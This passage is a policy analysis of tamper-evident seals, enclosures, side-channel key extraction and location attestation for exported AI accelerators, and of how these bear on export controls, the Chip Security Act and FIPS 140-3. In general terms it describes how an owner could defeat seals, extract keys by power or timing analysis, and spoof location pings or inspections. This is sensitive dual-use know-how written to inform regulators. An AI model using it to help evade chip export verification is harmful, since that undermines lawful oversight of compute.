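At the median figures, a smuggler with 2,400 sealed accelerators could open and reseal them all in about 29 hours for $216 in supplies. He would first have to practise, which often took the Los Alamos team much longer than devising the attack. But practising and resealing would be little work compared with extracting 2,400 keys, so ordinary seals would add almost nothing to the time and money he needs.

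The Los Alamos figures are better evidence of how quickly people can open seals than of how often inspectors would miss the tampering. The team developed 393 attacks and proved 7% of them in blind tests with the people who used or inspected the seals. It tested another 7% less formally. For 52%, a demonstration or briefing convinced the users. For the remaining 34%, the team had no users to ask and relied on its own judgement.

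Johnston and Warner describe a direct test of inspectors' ability to detect tampering, held at a 2006 symposium on seals. A college student tampered with packages using low-tech methods, and 71 tamper-detection experts did no better than random guessing at identifying them. Product packaging differs from a seal on a circuit board, but the result is discouraging for a regulator whose inspectors would have to check hundreds of servers in a day.

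Training would help inspectors, who need to know the likely attacks and practise on defeated seals. Johnston found simple, cheap countermeasures for 60% of the attacks, mostly changes to how people install and inspect the seals. Manufacturers tend to overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat (Johnston 2006, *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals*), so a regulator should probably pay for its own tests too.

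The suspects in one smuggling case didn't need to defeat a seal. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men over $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, they sent many of the servers to China and staged thousands of non-working replicas for the manufacturer's audit. Before a later government inspection, one of the men and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded them. One defendant has since pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

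Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, conclude from the case that inspectors should examine stickers for tampering and check that the equipment works. For a stronger check, inspectors can switch on a chip and request a signed report from it. A hollow replica would fail this test, but a smuggler who had extracted the original chip's key could hide a cheap computer in the replica and use it to sign the report.

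### Enclosures proposed for AI hardware

Several proposals would put the whole accelerator inside an enclosure that reacts to intrusion. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the enclosure contains the AI chip, its memory and a second processor that can check what the chip is doing. If the enclosure detects tampering, it wipes the key that signs reports. It could also disable the chip permanently by blowing many tiny fuses.

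*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares ways to detect a break-in. A fine mesh of conductors in the walls changes its electrical resistance if someone cuts it. A radio transmitter inside the enclosure can detect changes in how its waves reflect, although tests of one prototype had used only metal probes. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) applies the radio method to whole systems. Both kinds of sensor need a battery, because otherwise an attacker could unplug the machine and open it undetected.

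An enclosure with a unique electrical pattern doesn't need a battery. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) describes a foil wrapped around a circuit board, or covers placed above and below it. The foil contains electrodes, and the capacitance between them varies from one foil to the next. At each start-up, the device measures this pattern and computes a key from it. If someone has damaged the foil, the pattern changes and the device can't recover the key or anything encrypted with it. Computing the key may take seconds, so the device also needs fast sensors to catch attacks while it is running.

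The difficulty with all these designs is fitting them to a hot, expensive chip that sometimes needs repair.

NVIDIA's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat. An enclosure wall between the chip and its heat sink has to be very thin and conduct heat well. If the enclosure contains the heat sink too, air or liquid has to pass through the wall. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests filling the air vents with metallised foam, which would let air through without leaving a straight path to the chip. Alternatively, a closed loop of liquid could carry heat to the wall and pass it to a second loop outside. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the fast data links between chips also have to cross the wall.

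Repairs become a bigger problem as the enclosure gets larger. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which operators physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, and if failures are independent, an enclosure around eight GPUs has a 3.5% chance of needing to be opened in a given year, and one around a rack of 72 GPUs has a 28% chance. Failures of fans, cables and memory would raise both figures. The manufacturer could include spare GPUs so that the rack keeps working after a few failures, but the owner would have to pay for them.

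False alarms are another problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that even a low rate could disrupt training on thousands of chips. If each enclosure gave a false alarm once a century on average, 10,000 enclosures would produce 100 a year. If every alarm destroyed a chip, the owner would lose 100 chips a year to false alarms, more than twice the 45 or so that would need replacing anyway. Erasing a key is a more proportionate response, provided the manufacturer can inspect the chip and issue a new key.

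Simple tamper evidence is closer to being ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates it as highly feasible within one to five years. Stronger enclosures are already sold for small security devices. In mid-2025, IBM and Private Machines together sold four products with the highest FIPS 140 level. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that governments could probably defeat even the best enclosures available, but it argues that a cheat would struggle to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed. The Los Alamos figures give little support for that argument if seals are the only protection, but cameras that the owner doesn't control would make tampering much riskier.

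The start-up TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post, jonathan h promises that its product will prevent modifications as small as a nanometre, but a side-channel attacker may not need to modify anything.

### Which measurements leave a mark

An attacker can measure an accelerator from several positions. No published study seems to have tested what marks these measurements leave, so the table below is based on how the attacks work.

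| Where the attacker measures | Mark that may remain | Normal work that leaves the same mark | Smallest sealed boundary that would record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software on the server | None | – | None |
| Power cable | None, or a worn connector | Replacing a power supply | Server, cable and power supply |
| Supply line on the circuit board | Solder residue or a missing component | Board repair | Board |
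| Server's memory slot | Light scratches on the contacts | Replacing a memory module | Server |
| Above the package, with the heat sink on | None | – | Enclosure around the board and heat sink |
| Under the heat sink | Disturbed screws and fresh thermal paste | Replacing the heat sink or paste | Board and heat sink |
| Inside the package | Cut or dissolved casing | None | Package |

A timing attack through software doesn't alter the hardware, so it leaves no physical tamper evidence. The attack's thousands of attestation requests might appear in the server's logs, but the owner can edit those.

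An attacker can measure power by fitting an adapter between the cable and the board, recording for a few days and then removing the adapter. Capacitors on the board smooth out rapid changes in current, so the signal is probably weaker at the cable than beside the chip. An attacker who needs a clearer signal can solder a probe to the board, which may leave residue, but a technician repairing the board would leave residue too.

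The attacks on Intel and AMD servers used an interposer in a memory slot. Operators change memory modules routinely, so a few scratches there don't prove tampering. A seal on the GPU wouldn't detect these attacks, because they target the server's processor.

An attacker can hold an antenna above the heat sink without touching anything, but the metal weakens the signal. To get a stronger signal, the attacker removes the heat sink and places a coil directly on the package. The chip still needs some cooling, but much less than at full load, because the AI cores can stay idle while the chip signs. Afterwards the attacker applies new thermal paste and puts the heat sink back, as a technician would. A seal across the screws would show that someone had removed the heat sink, but not whether they did it for an attack or for maintenance.

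Only an attack from the last position in the table leaves a mark that normal maintenance doesn't. The attack on Google's Titan key was one example, because the researchers had to open the chip's package.

An inspector who checks the wrong boundary will miss signs of tampering elsewhere. Suppose an H100 has a tamper-evident seal on its package but none on its board. The owner can remove the heat sink, solder a probe next to the package and record side-channel traces for a month without breaking the seal. The inspector would correctly report that nobody has opened the package, but this does not show whether anyone has tampered with the board. Under FIPS 140-3, tamper evidence is likewise limited to the certified boundary.

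Extending the boundary to the board or the whole server covers more of these positions. But electricity and data still have to enter the enclosure, so an owner can measure current where the power cable goes in and time the chip's responses. The designer would have to put a filter or voltage regulator inside to smooth the current. Government facilities use similar methods to contain emissions, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting advanced AI models from foreign governments, calls for shielded racks and power conditioning. These measures protect a data centre from spies outside, but an owner who is the adversary is already inside the shielding, and only an enclosure the owner can't open would block access to the signal.

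Such an enclosure would be useful even if some signal escaped. If a probe at the power inlet gave a tenth of the correlation of a coil on the package, the owner would need about a hundred times as many traces. A patient owner might still collect them, but the enclosure and masking together could make the attack impractical. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests a similar combination, adding side-channel requirements to standards like the higher FIPS 140 levels.

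Tamper evidence is more useful against other kinds of cheating. An owner who knows that an inspector will examine the package has a reason not to drill into it, particularly if he has only a few chips and can't explain a missing one. Seals between a GPU and its server also make it harder to replace the GPU with a cheaper one. Even a seal that an expert could defeat in a minute might deter a technician who has never practised defeating one.

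### How many chips to inspect

Most regulators couldn't afford to examine every chip, so they would check a random sample. If an inspector checks n of N chips and m of them have a mark, the chance of missing every marked chip is approximately

(1 − n/N)^m

If 100 of 10,000 chips are marked, an inspector who samples 300 has about a 95% chance of finding at least one marked chip. That chance is much lower when only a few chips are marked.

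| Chips with a visible mark, out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 295 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,590 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 0 | 0% | No sample is large enough |

Sampling therefore works best against a smuggler who needs hundreds of keys. A dishonest cloud operator needs only one, and a single inspection would miss the chip it came from 97% of the time. If the inspector came every month and drew a new sample of 300 each time, the chance of checking that chip at least once in a year would be only 31%.

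These figures assume that inspectors notice every mark they look at. If they noticed only half of them, the chance of catching the owner with 100 marked chips would fall from 95% to 78%. Inspectors also have to choose the sample from a list of serial numbers, because an owner who chose it would leave out the marked chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that owners send randomly selected chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Inspectors there could remove the heat sink and look at the package, which is hardly practical in a running data centre.

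Maintenance makes a positive result harder to interpret. Suppose technicians replace the thermal paste on 5% of chips each year, and the owner has removed the heat sinks from another 1% to attack them. A sample of 300 would contain about 15 chips with fresh paste from maintenance and three from the attack. The owner could claim that all 18 had been serviced. To challenge this, the regulator would need repair records from someone the owner doesn't control, or a rule that only approved technicians may remove a heat sink.

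Tamper evidence can't reveal an attack that leaves no mark, however many chips are attacked. An owner could extract the keys of all 10,000 chips by timing their operations or measuring power at the cable, and an inspector who examined every chip would find nothing wrong. The inspector could still discover missing chips. If the owner had sent 100 chips abroad, a request to see 300 of the 10,000, chosen at random, would include at least one missing chip 95% of the time, but the inspector would have to recognise any replica offered in its place.

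## Whether tamper evidence suffices for export controls and verification agreements

Whether tamper evidence is enough depends on who holds the chip, what they could do with its key, and how soon anyone would discover a false report. An inspector who finds no sign of tampering on a chip has at least confirmed that the chip is there. A regulator looking for smuggled chips may need little more than that confirmation, but it is almost useless to a hospital that wants to keep its records private.

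### The argument for tamper-evident chips

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the firmware is valid and up to date, sign reports about how the owner uses the chip and, where the rules require a licence, stop the chip when the licence lapses. As a "relatively feasible next step", CNAS suggests chips on which any tampering attempt leaves indelible evidence, and argues that these could be secure enough where officials can occasionally inspect the hardware. Later generations would move towards full tamper-proofing, so that inspections mattered less. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make the hardware secure enough.

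The argument that tamper evidence suffices relies on deterrence. Deterrence works only if a successful attack leaves a mark, an inspector notices it before the damage is done, and the owner fears the penalty more than he values the gain. The Los Alamos tests of seals already cast doubt on how often inspectors would notice. Side channels are a more basic problem because a successful attack may leave no mark, as Korkikian's attack on a certified TPM showed. Inspections wouldn't deter an owner who could do the same to an H100.

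The case for relying on tamper evidence is stronger when the owner wants to change what the chip does, for example by removing a licence check. The owner has to alter the hardware or disturb it while it runs, and either may leave traces. CNAS's executive summary seems to address this kind of attack and doesn't mention side channels.

CNAS distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. Tamper evidence is mainly useful in the covert setting, where an owner cheats but wants to look compliant, because an owner who cheats openly doesn't care what an inspector sees. But an owner who cheats covertly also has the most to gain from an attack that leaves no mark.

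CNAS recommended a public prize for finding flaws in the hardware security of current AI chips. There is still no published evidence on whether an H100's key leaks, and the prize would be a cheap way to find out.

The table compares four uses of attestation. Its entries for the attacker's means and for how long a false report could last are rough judgements.

| Use | Who holds the chip | What a stolen key allows | Attacker's means | Inspectors' access | How long a false report could last |
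|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a cloud customer's data | Cloud operator | Reading customers' data | Thousands of dollars or more; years | Usually none | Indefinitely |
| Checking where exported chips are | Buyer or shell company | Hiding that chips have gone | Millions of dollars; months | Occasional visits | Until the next visit |
| Licensing chips to operate | Whoever has the smuggled chip | Obtaining licences, in some designs | A company's or state's budget; years | None | The chip's working life |
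| Verifying an agreement between states | A government or its companies | Hiding a prohibited training run | An intelligence agency's budget; years | Whatever the agreement allows | Until after the run |

### Protecting a cloud customer's data

A hospital that rents an H100 gets very little from tamper evidence. It never visits the data centre, so it would not see the signs of tampering, and a dishonest operator needs only one stolen key to read its records. Counting the chips or checking their location would not reveal the theft, because the operator has no reason to move them. Revoking the key would come too late to protect the records.

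Many hospitals can reasonably accept this risk. A large cloud provider would lose a lot of business if customers caught it stealing data, and most customers worry more about outside hackers or a dishonest technician. The provider's guards and sealed racks are a fair defence against a technician, who rarely gets hours alone with a server.

A customer who does distrust the operator needs a GPU that resists key extraction, and also a server processor that resists attacks like TEE.fail.

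### Checking where exported chips are

A regulator can check whether 2,400 accelerators are still in Malaysia without trusting any key. Inspectors could pick servers at random, disconnect them from outside networks and give each a large calculation with fresh inputs and a time limit. A real H100 would finish in time, but a cheap computer hidden inside a replica wouldn't. The test shows how many working accelerators are in the building, though not whether a particular chip is the one on the regulator's list. A smuggler who has sent the chips to China couldn't pass it, even if he had extracted their keys.

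This method is weak between visits, when a smuggler with stolen keys can move the chips and keep sending reports. If inspectors visit at random times, once a year on average, he has about a 37% chance of going a full year without a visit. The risk of inspection may be enough to deter an established company with a business to lose, but a shell company could have closed by the time the inspectors arrive.

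Regulators can also use network delay to check a chip's location between visits. In the scheme CNAS described in its later working paper, servers in known places send each chip a short message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a signed reply within 5 milliseconds, whatever signed it is within 500 kilometres. An owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster. Forwarding the message to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, would therefore fail, because the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds.

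The chip's signing time weakens this limit. If an honest chip needs 16 milliseconds to sign, as OpenTitan's post-quantum program would on average, the regulator has to accept replies that take 21 milliseconds. The limit then grows to 2,100 kilometres, which still excludes Shenzhen, but only narrowly.

A more serious problem is that the check measures the distance to the key, which may have been copied from the chip. A smuggler who has extracted the key can answer every ping from a laptop in Kuala Lumpur, wherever the chip is. Measuring network delay is therefore a good defence against owners who haven't extracted keys, probably the great majority, but a smuggler who has can defeat it by keeping a computer in the right region.

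Extracting keys one chip at a time may not always pay, but the cost is unlikely to stop a large smuggler. According to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), US prosecutors allege that about $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. A hypothetical $10 million key-extraction laboratory would add about 2% to the cost of those servers.

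Time is a bigger obstacle. If a server with eight GPUs costs $300,000, also an assumption, $510 million buys about 13,600 GPUs. A laboratory with 100 benches, each extracting one key a day, would need 136 days to process them all. The smuggler would have to employ dozens of people who might reveal the operation, and the chips would lose value in the meantime. This makes fast, large-scale smuggling considerably harder, but only if extraction takes hours or days per chip. If the chips had a timing leak that software could exploit, the smuggler could attack them all at once.

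An owner could try to save time by extracting keys from only some of the chips and reporting the rest as broken. Operators replace only about 0.45% of such GPUs a year, so a claim that 20% had failed would look suspicious. A regulator could also require owners to hand over broken chips.

Side-channel resistance is useful for export controls but not always essential. Frequent, unannounced visits can catch a smuggler even if the chips leak their keys. A regulator that can make fewer visits depends more on those keys staying secret.

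### NVIDIA's location software

The requirement that NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 relies on its Fleet Intelligence product. NVIDIA first presented this as an optional GPU-monitoring service that customers would install themselves. Exame reports that it became a condition for new cloud partners in Southeast Asia in early November 2026. NVIDIA says the service now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and the company will also continue its own checks at customers' sites.

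A small program on each server collects readings such as temperature, power use and errors, and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud service. On Blackwell and on Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest generation, the program also obtains signed evidence from the GPU, and NVIDIA's verification service checks this evidence daily or on demand. NVIDIA does not support this attestation on the H100's generation, so an owner who wanted to fake an H100 might not need its key. He could try altering the monitoring program, which is open source, to send invented readings.

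NVIDIA's technical description doesn't mention any protection against key extraction and contains little about location. Customers enrol their machines in groups that correspond to physical sites, but these groupings only record what the customer has declared. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* describes an optional check that compares response times with expected values. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA hasn't given a start date for the new requirement or the exact audit method.

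A location check can fail even if nobody steals a key. If the service times an ordinary network reply and collects the GPU's signature separately, an owner could answer the timed message from Malaysia and take as long as needed to get the signature from a chip in China. To prevent this, the service has to time the signed reply itself.

### Licensing chips to operate

In a licensing scheme, the chip works only while it has a valid licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. In one version, which CNAS calls offline licensing, the chip uses up the licence as it performs calculations, then slows down or stops. The aim is to make smuggled chips useless. Tamper evidence contributes almost nothing here because inspectors can't reach a smuggled chip to examine it, so the chip itself has to resist its owner's attacks.

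Side channels aren't necessarily a problem for licensing, because the manufacturer can sign each licence with a private key that the chip doesn't contain. An owner can't extract that key from the chip, so he has to defeat the check, for example with a brief voltage drop, on every chip he wants to use and perhaps every time it starts. But if the chip and the manufacturer share a secret for checking licences, an owner who extracts it can write his own licences.

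The attestation key matters if the manufacturer renews a chip's licence only after the chip proves that it is in a permitted country. A smuggler who has extracted the key could use a laptop in Malaysia to sign the proof, receive the new licence and forward it to the genuine chip in China.

Revocation is more powerful with licensing than without it, because the manufacturer could refuse the next licence and the chip would stop working. A monthly licence would limit further use to at most a month after discovery. Shorter licences would limit it further, but honest owners would lose the use of their chips sooner if the licensing service failed.

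### Verifying an agreement between states

A government that has signed an agreement on AI may have more money, time and expertise than any smuggler. It can destroy hundreds of chips for practice and might obtain NVIDIA's design documents through espionage. It could use stolen keys to hide a training run that the agreement prohibits. If the run takes three months and inspectors find out after a year, the government will already have the model.

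Inspectors could still enforce a limit on the number of chips at declared sites by counting them. A limit on how the chips are used is harder to check, because counting chips does not show what they have computed. Inspectors would need trustworthy signed reports or some other record of the work to check that.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025), a supervised research project, surveys the alternatives. Inspectors could record the traffic between servers, rerun random parts of a declared training run on chips they trust, measure power use, install tamper-evident cameras or interview staff. Each method has weaknesses. Power sensors, for instance, would have to be made and installed by the million and would reliably catch only large violations. But the methods are largely independent, so a government would have to defeat several at once.

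Tamper-evident chips might be good enough if an agreement includes several of these checks, since a stolen key would let a government fake only part of the evidence, but they are plainly insufficient if the agreement relies mainly on signed reports. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes adding side-channel requirements to security standards, which is consistent with this view.

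If private keys could leak through side channels, true reports would also be less convincing, because a government caught breaking the agreement could claim that a rival had forged the evidence. Side-channel protection would help settle that dispute, but it wouldn't reassure a government that suspects NVIDIA of keeping copies of the keys.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of location checking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation with minimal changes. Congress hadn't yet released the final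 text or voted on it.

The most recent detailed text is a June version, which Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips that companies export. Commerce could choose among several kinds:

- regular on-site audits or inventories
- periodic "attestations" from a reliable company that all the chips are accounted for
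- timed pings from trusted servers
- any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The attestations in the bill are statements by companies, not reports signed by chips, so the Commerce Department could comply without relying on a chip's key.

The June text doesn't require resistance to key extraction or mention side channels. It lets Commerce require companies to report evidence of tampering, including attempts to "spoof" or "falsify" a security mechanism. Signing a false location report with a stolen key would surely count as such an attempt, but a company can't report a theft that left no evidence.

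The text also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This provision was probably meant to reassure manufacturers that they wouldn't have to redesign their chips. But masking and similar protections often must be built into the circuit, so Commerce would be unlikely to require them for location checks in the first set of rules.

Commerce could deal with key extraction later. Within two years of the law taking effect, it would have to assess stronger mechanisms, including how easily owners could manipulate them and what it would cost to circumvent them at scale. A serious assessment would measure how many traces an attacker needs to extract a key. Commerce could then take up to two more years to require improvements, or decide not to. If the bill becomes law in December 2026, requirements for stronger chips might not arrive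 until the end of 2030.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises these long deadlines and objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows the date can prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the second objection is important for chips that may leak. If the regulator can't rely on signed reports, it depends on visits, and an owner with several sites could use predictable visits to show inspectors the same accelerators more than once. Commerce could fix this by requiring unannounced audits in its regulations.

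The expected budget also suggests that there would be few government inspectors. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bureau that enforces export controls would need ten more full-time employees under the bill, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. CBO expects them to write regulations, process licence applications, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Companies would probably have to do most of the audits themselves, and a company that sells chips has some incentive not to audit thoroughly.

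### Objections from vendors, China and privacy advocates

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, has said that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that NVIDIA didn't respond to a request to confirm the claim. NVIDIA's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers makes the association's objection less persuasive. But "untested" is still partly valid, because nobody has shown publicly that the software works against an owner who has extracted a key.

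Manufacturers may also worry that foreign customers will switch to chips without such controls. The June text would let Commerce waive the requirements if they unduly burdened US competitiveness and other enforcement powers had proved insufficient.

According to Briefly, Chinese authorities have alleged that NVIDIA's products contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, which NVIDIA denies. Operating licences would make this concern more credible, because a manufacturer could in effect switch off a chip by refusing to renew its licence. The June text states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch. Protecting a key against side channels is less contentious, because it gives no government or company any new control over the chip.

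Privacy objections depend on how much a mechanism reveals. CNAS warns against repeating the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device with a built-in back door that gave officials access to private data. A timed ping reveals roughly how far away a chip is but nothing about its work. Fleet Intelligence sends NVIDIA readings of how heavily customers use their GPUs, which a cloud provider might reasonably consider commercially sensitive. Customers can inspect the program's source code to see what it collects. The June text would require Commerce to explain how its rules apply in countries with strict privacy laws or laws that keep data within their borders.

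## Whether low security levels should require side-channel protection

The H100 is certified at Level 2, where NIST has refused to require side-channel protection. NIST's 2007 draft of FIPS 140-3 required protection against power analysis only at Level 4 and above. Eight commenters wanted it at Level 2 or 3, according to the Federal Register notice *Announcing Revised Draft Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3* (2009). NIST moved the requirement down only to Level 3. It accepted that power analysis leaves no physical trace, but explained that tamper evidence at Level 2 protects against an "unprepared attacker", whereas someone who measures power use has to bring equipment.

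By this reasoning, a Level 2 certificate gives no assurance against a smuggler with a laboratory. A regulator who wants that assurance needs either a change to the rules for low levels or a separate requirement for accelerators.

### What companies and laboratories told NIST

The companies that argued hardest for stricter rules had a commercial interest in them. Cryptography Research, whose founders discovered power analysis, held patents on countermeasures, sold test equipment and offered to train the laboratories. The testing companies Brightsight and Riscure sold their own side-channel tools. NIST published the companies' proposals, along with its replies, in the comments on the 2007 draft.

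| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography Research | Simple power analysis, and differential attacks with under 1,000 traces | Timing, and differential attacks with under 50,000 traces | Advanced attacks with over 100,000 traces |
| Brightsight | Simple power analysis | Timing, and differential attacks with up to 5,000 traces | Differential attacks with up to 50,000 traces |
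| Riscure | No proposal | Basic attacks of every kind | Advanced attacks |
| NIST's 2009 draft | None | Timing, power and electromagnetic attacks | Timing, power and electromagnetic attacks |

Cryptography Research argued that tamper evidence means little if an attacker can take the key without touching the seal. It pointed out that a suitable oscilloscope had just sold on eBay for $338, and that some high-school students had carried out simple power analysis as a class project. Its commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and James Cottrell of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, also asked for protection against power analysis at Level 3, at least for modules that use one common form of AES.

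Even the strictest of these proposals would have done little to protect accelerators, because a trace limit that suits a stolen smart card is far too low when the attacker owns the chip. At the assumed rate of one attestation report per second, an H100's owner could collect 1,000 traces in 17 minutes and 50,000 in 14 hours.

Other companies worried about how the rules would work in practice. Atlan, a testing laboratory, argued that NIST couldn't include a requirement unless every laboratory could test it consistently. Laboratories have an interest in this because they must defend their verdicts to paying customers. SafeNet, which made hardware security modules, asked whether protection against timing attacks had to be on all the time. Some methods slow a module down considerably, and SafeNet expected that some customers wouldn't want to accept the slowdown for a Level 3 certificate.

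In the second round of comments, some commenters wanted to make the section on non-invasive attacks mandatory for every module, while others wanted to drop it from the standard, according to the Federal Register's *NIST Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3 (Second Draft)* (2012). NIST asked the public for more comments on the section.

### The argument for a requirement

The argument for requiring side-channel protection at low security levels has four premises: accelerators are certified at those levels, owners can measure them for as long as they like, buyers treat a certificate as assurance, and hardening a root of trust is affordable.

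The H100 supports the premise about low levels, but it is only one chip. A critic could also reply that a regulator who wants more protection should ask for Level 3, where NIST put the side-channel requirement. But Level 3 has other requirements, such as a strong enclosure or hard coating, that are awkward for a chip that runs hot and sometimes needs repair. Until NIST approves a leakage test, a Level 3 certificate also gives no more assurance about side channels than a Level 2 one.

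An owner can clearly take his time. Cisco, whose own products had to comply, made a similar point when it asked NIST to drop the rule requiring an opaque covering at Level 2. It argued that an attacker who wants to see inside a module will buy several and take them apart in his own laboratory. The same observation is a reason to add protection against side-channel attacks, which the covering can't stop.

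A GPU maker could object that a probe on the board picks up the whole chip's power use, and the signing engine accounts for only a small part of it. SafeNet asked NIST whether such a design would count as protection. The design does raise the number of traces an attacker needs, but nobody has published how much it helps on an H100. A better objection is that FIPS 140-3 is meant to protect federal agencies' information. An agency has no reason to attack its own chips, so NIST could fairly say that smugglers are outside the standard's scope. This objection doesn't make the chip any safer, but it is a good reason to put the requirement in export rules instead of FIPS.

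Sellers encourage buyers to treat a certificate as assurance. Corsec, a consultancy that guides companies through certification, described the H100's validation as "reassurance and third-party confirmation" that the product meets rigorous government requirements. A careful buyer can read the security policy to find out what the laboratory tested. If the problem is that buyers misunderstand certificates, clearer certificates would cost less than a new test. According to *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025), an industry conference report by the testing laboratory atsec, the CMVP has already begun asking vendors to keep broader product claims out of one field on the certificate. The CMVP could also add a line stating that nobody has tested the module for leakage. This would help a hospital choose a supplier, but a regulator would still not know whether the key leaks.

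Hardening is practical for a large accelerator, because the extra circuits for one protected signing block would take up about 0.01% of the chip. The slowdown also matters little. Stan Kladko of BKP Security Labs told Route Fifty (2007), a news site about government technology, that countermeasures could easily halve a chip's performance, but Paul Kocher, president of Cryptography Research, replied that nobody would notice if a calculation took two milliseconds instead of one.

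The objection is that most certified products aren't large accelerators. NIST's testing list includes a cockpit voice recorder and several satellite modems, whose makers may sell too few units to spread the engineering cost. In 2007 they might also have had to pay Cryptography Research for a licence, as Infineon began doing in 2008. Cryptography Research's patents from the 1990s have since expired, so the licensing cost has probably fallen.

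The four premises are therefore reasonably strong for accelerators, although the one about low levels is based on a small sample. They are much weaker for the average module at Level 1 or 2, so they support a rule for accelerators better than a rule for all modules.

### The argument against

Many modules at low security levels are software. Microsoft, Oracle, Red Hat and SUSE alone account for 32 of the 225 modules on NIST's testing list of 28 November 2026, and all 32 appear to be software. A library's developers can write constant-time code but can't control how much current a customer's processor draws, so the same library might leak on one processor and not on another. NIST's 2009 draft limited software to Level 2 overall, so a strict power-analysis rule at Levels 1 and 2 would have left software with no level it could reliably reach.

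Other modules are kept where an attacker can't easily bring a probe, such as the guarded facilities that the Federal Register (2019) gives as one setting for the four levels. An agency that already pays for guards would gain little from paying for masking too. Guards don't offer the same protection in a smuggler's data centre, because the attacker there is the owner who employs them.

In comments to NIST, Chris Brych of the testing laboratory DOMUS noted that users can't see whether someone has tampered with a chip inside a computer, and asked whether federal employees would have to take their computers apart to check. This weakens NIST's case for relying on tamper evidence at Level 2, because such evidence does little to protect an embedded chip, such as an accelerator, if nobody inspects it.

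The cost of testing depends heavily on how strict the test is. BKP estimated in 2007 that power analysis would add $5,000 to $10,000 to an evaluation, about a fifth of the total cost, and take one or two person-weeks. BKP already sold power-analysis testing, so it had some reason to make the work sound manageable. It was also proposing a very low standard that only required a module to protect its key from an attacker with a single power measurement. Tests with millions of traces would cost more, and the three person-months that ENISA expects for a demanding smart-card evaluation are probably a better guide.

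Laboratories also disagree about what a test should measure. Ray Snouffer, who managed NIST's security testing group in 2007, told Route Fifty that NIST only sets requirements "where there is a test available". NIST has since adopted a requirement for Levels 3 and 4 without an approved test, but the requirement has no effect until NIST approves one.

Certification is already slow. The H100 went on the testing list on 22 February 2024, according to sec-certs, and received its certificate 29 months later. One of Amazon's security engines for its cloud servers spent at least 377 days in the CMVP's process. It waited 329 of those days for a review that took 25, according to sec-certs. The CMVP is trying to shorten the queue by automating parts of its work, but in April 2026 its staff were still presenting a plan for adopting the new system, according to atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic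 Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026*.

Most of this delay is unrelated to laboratory testing time. Two extra weeks of testing would have added less than 2% to the H100's 29 months. A failed test would be much more serious, because the vendor might have to redesign the chip and manufacture it again. Vendors could reduce this risk by testing the signing engine on a small trial chip before they finish the full design.

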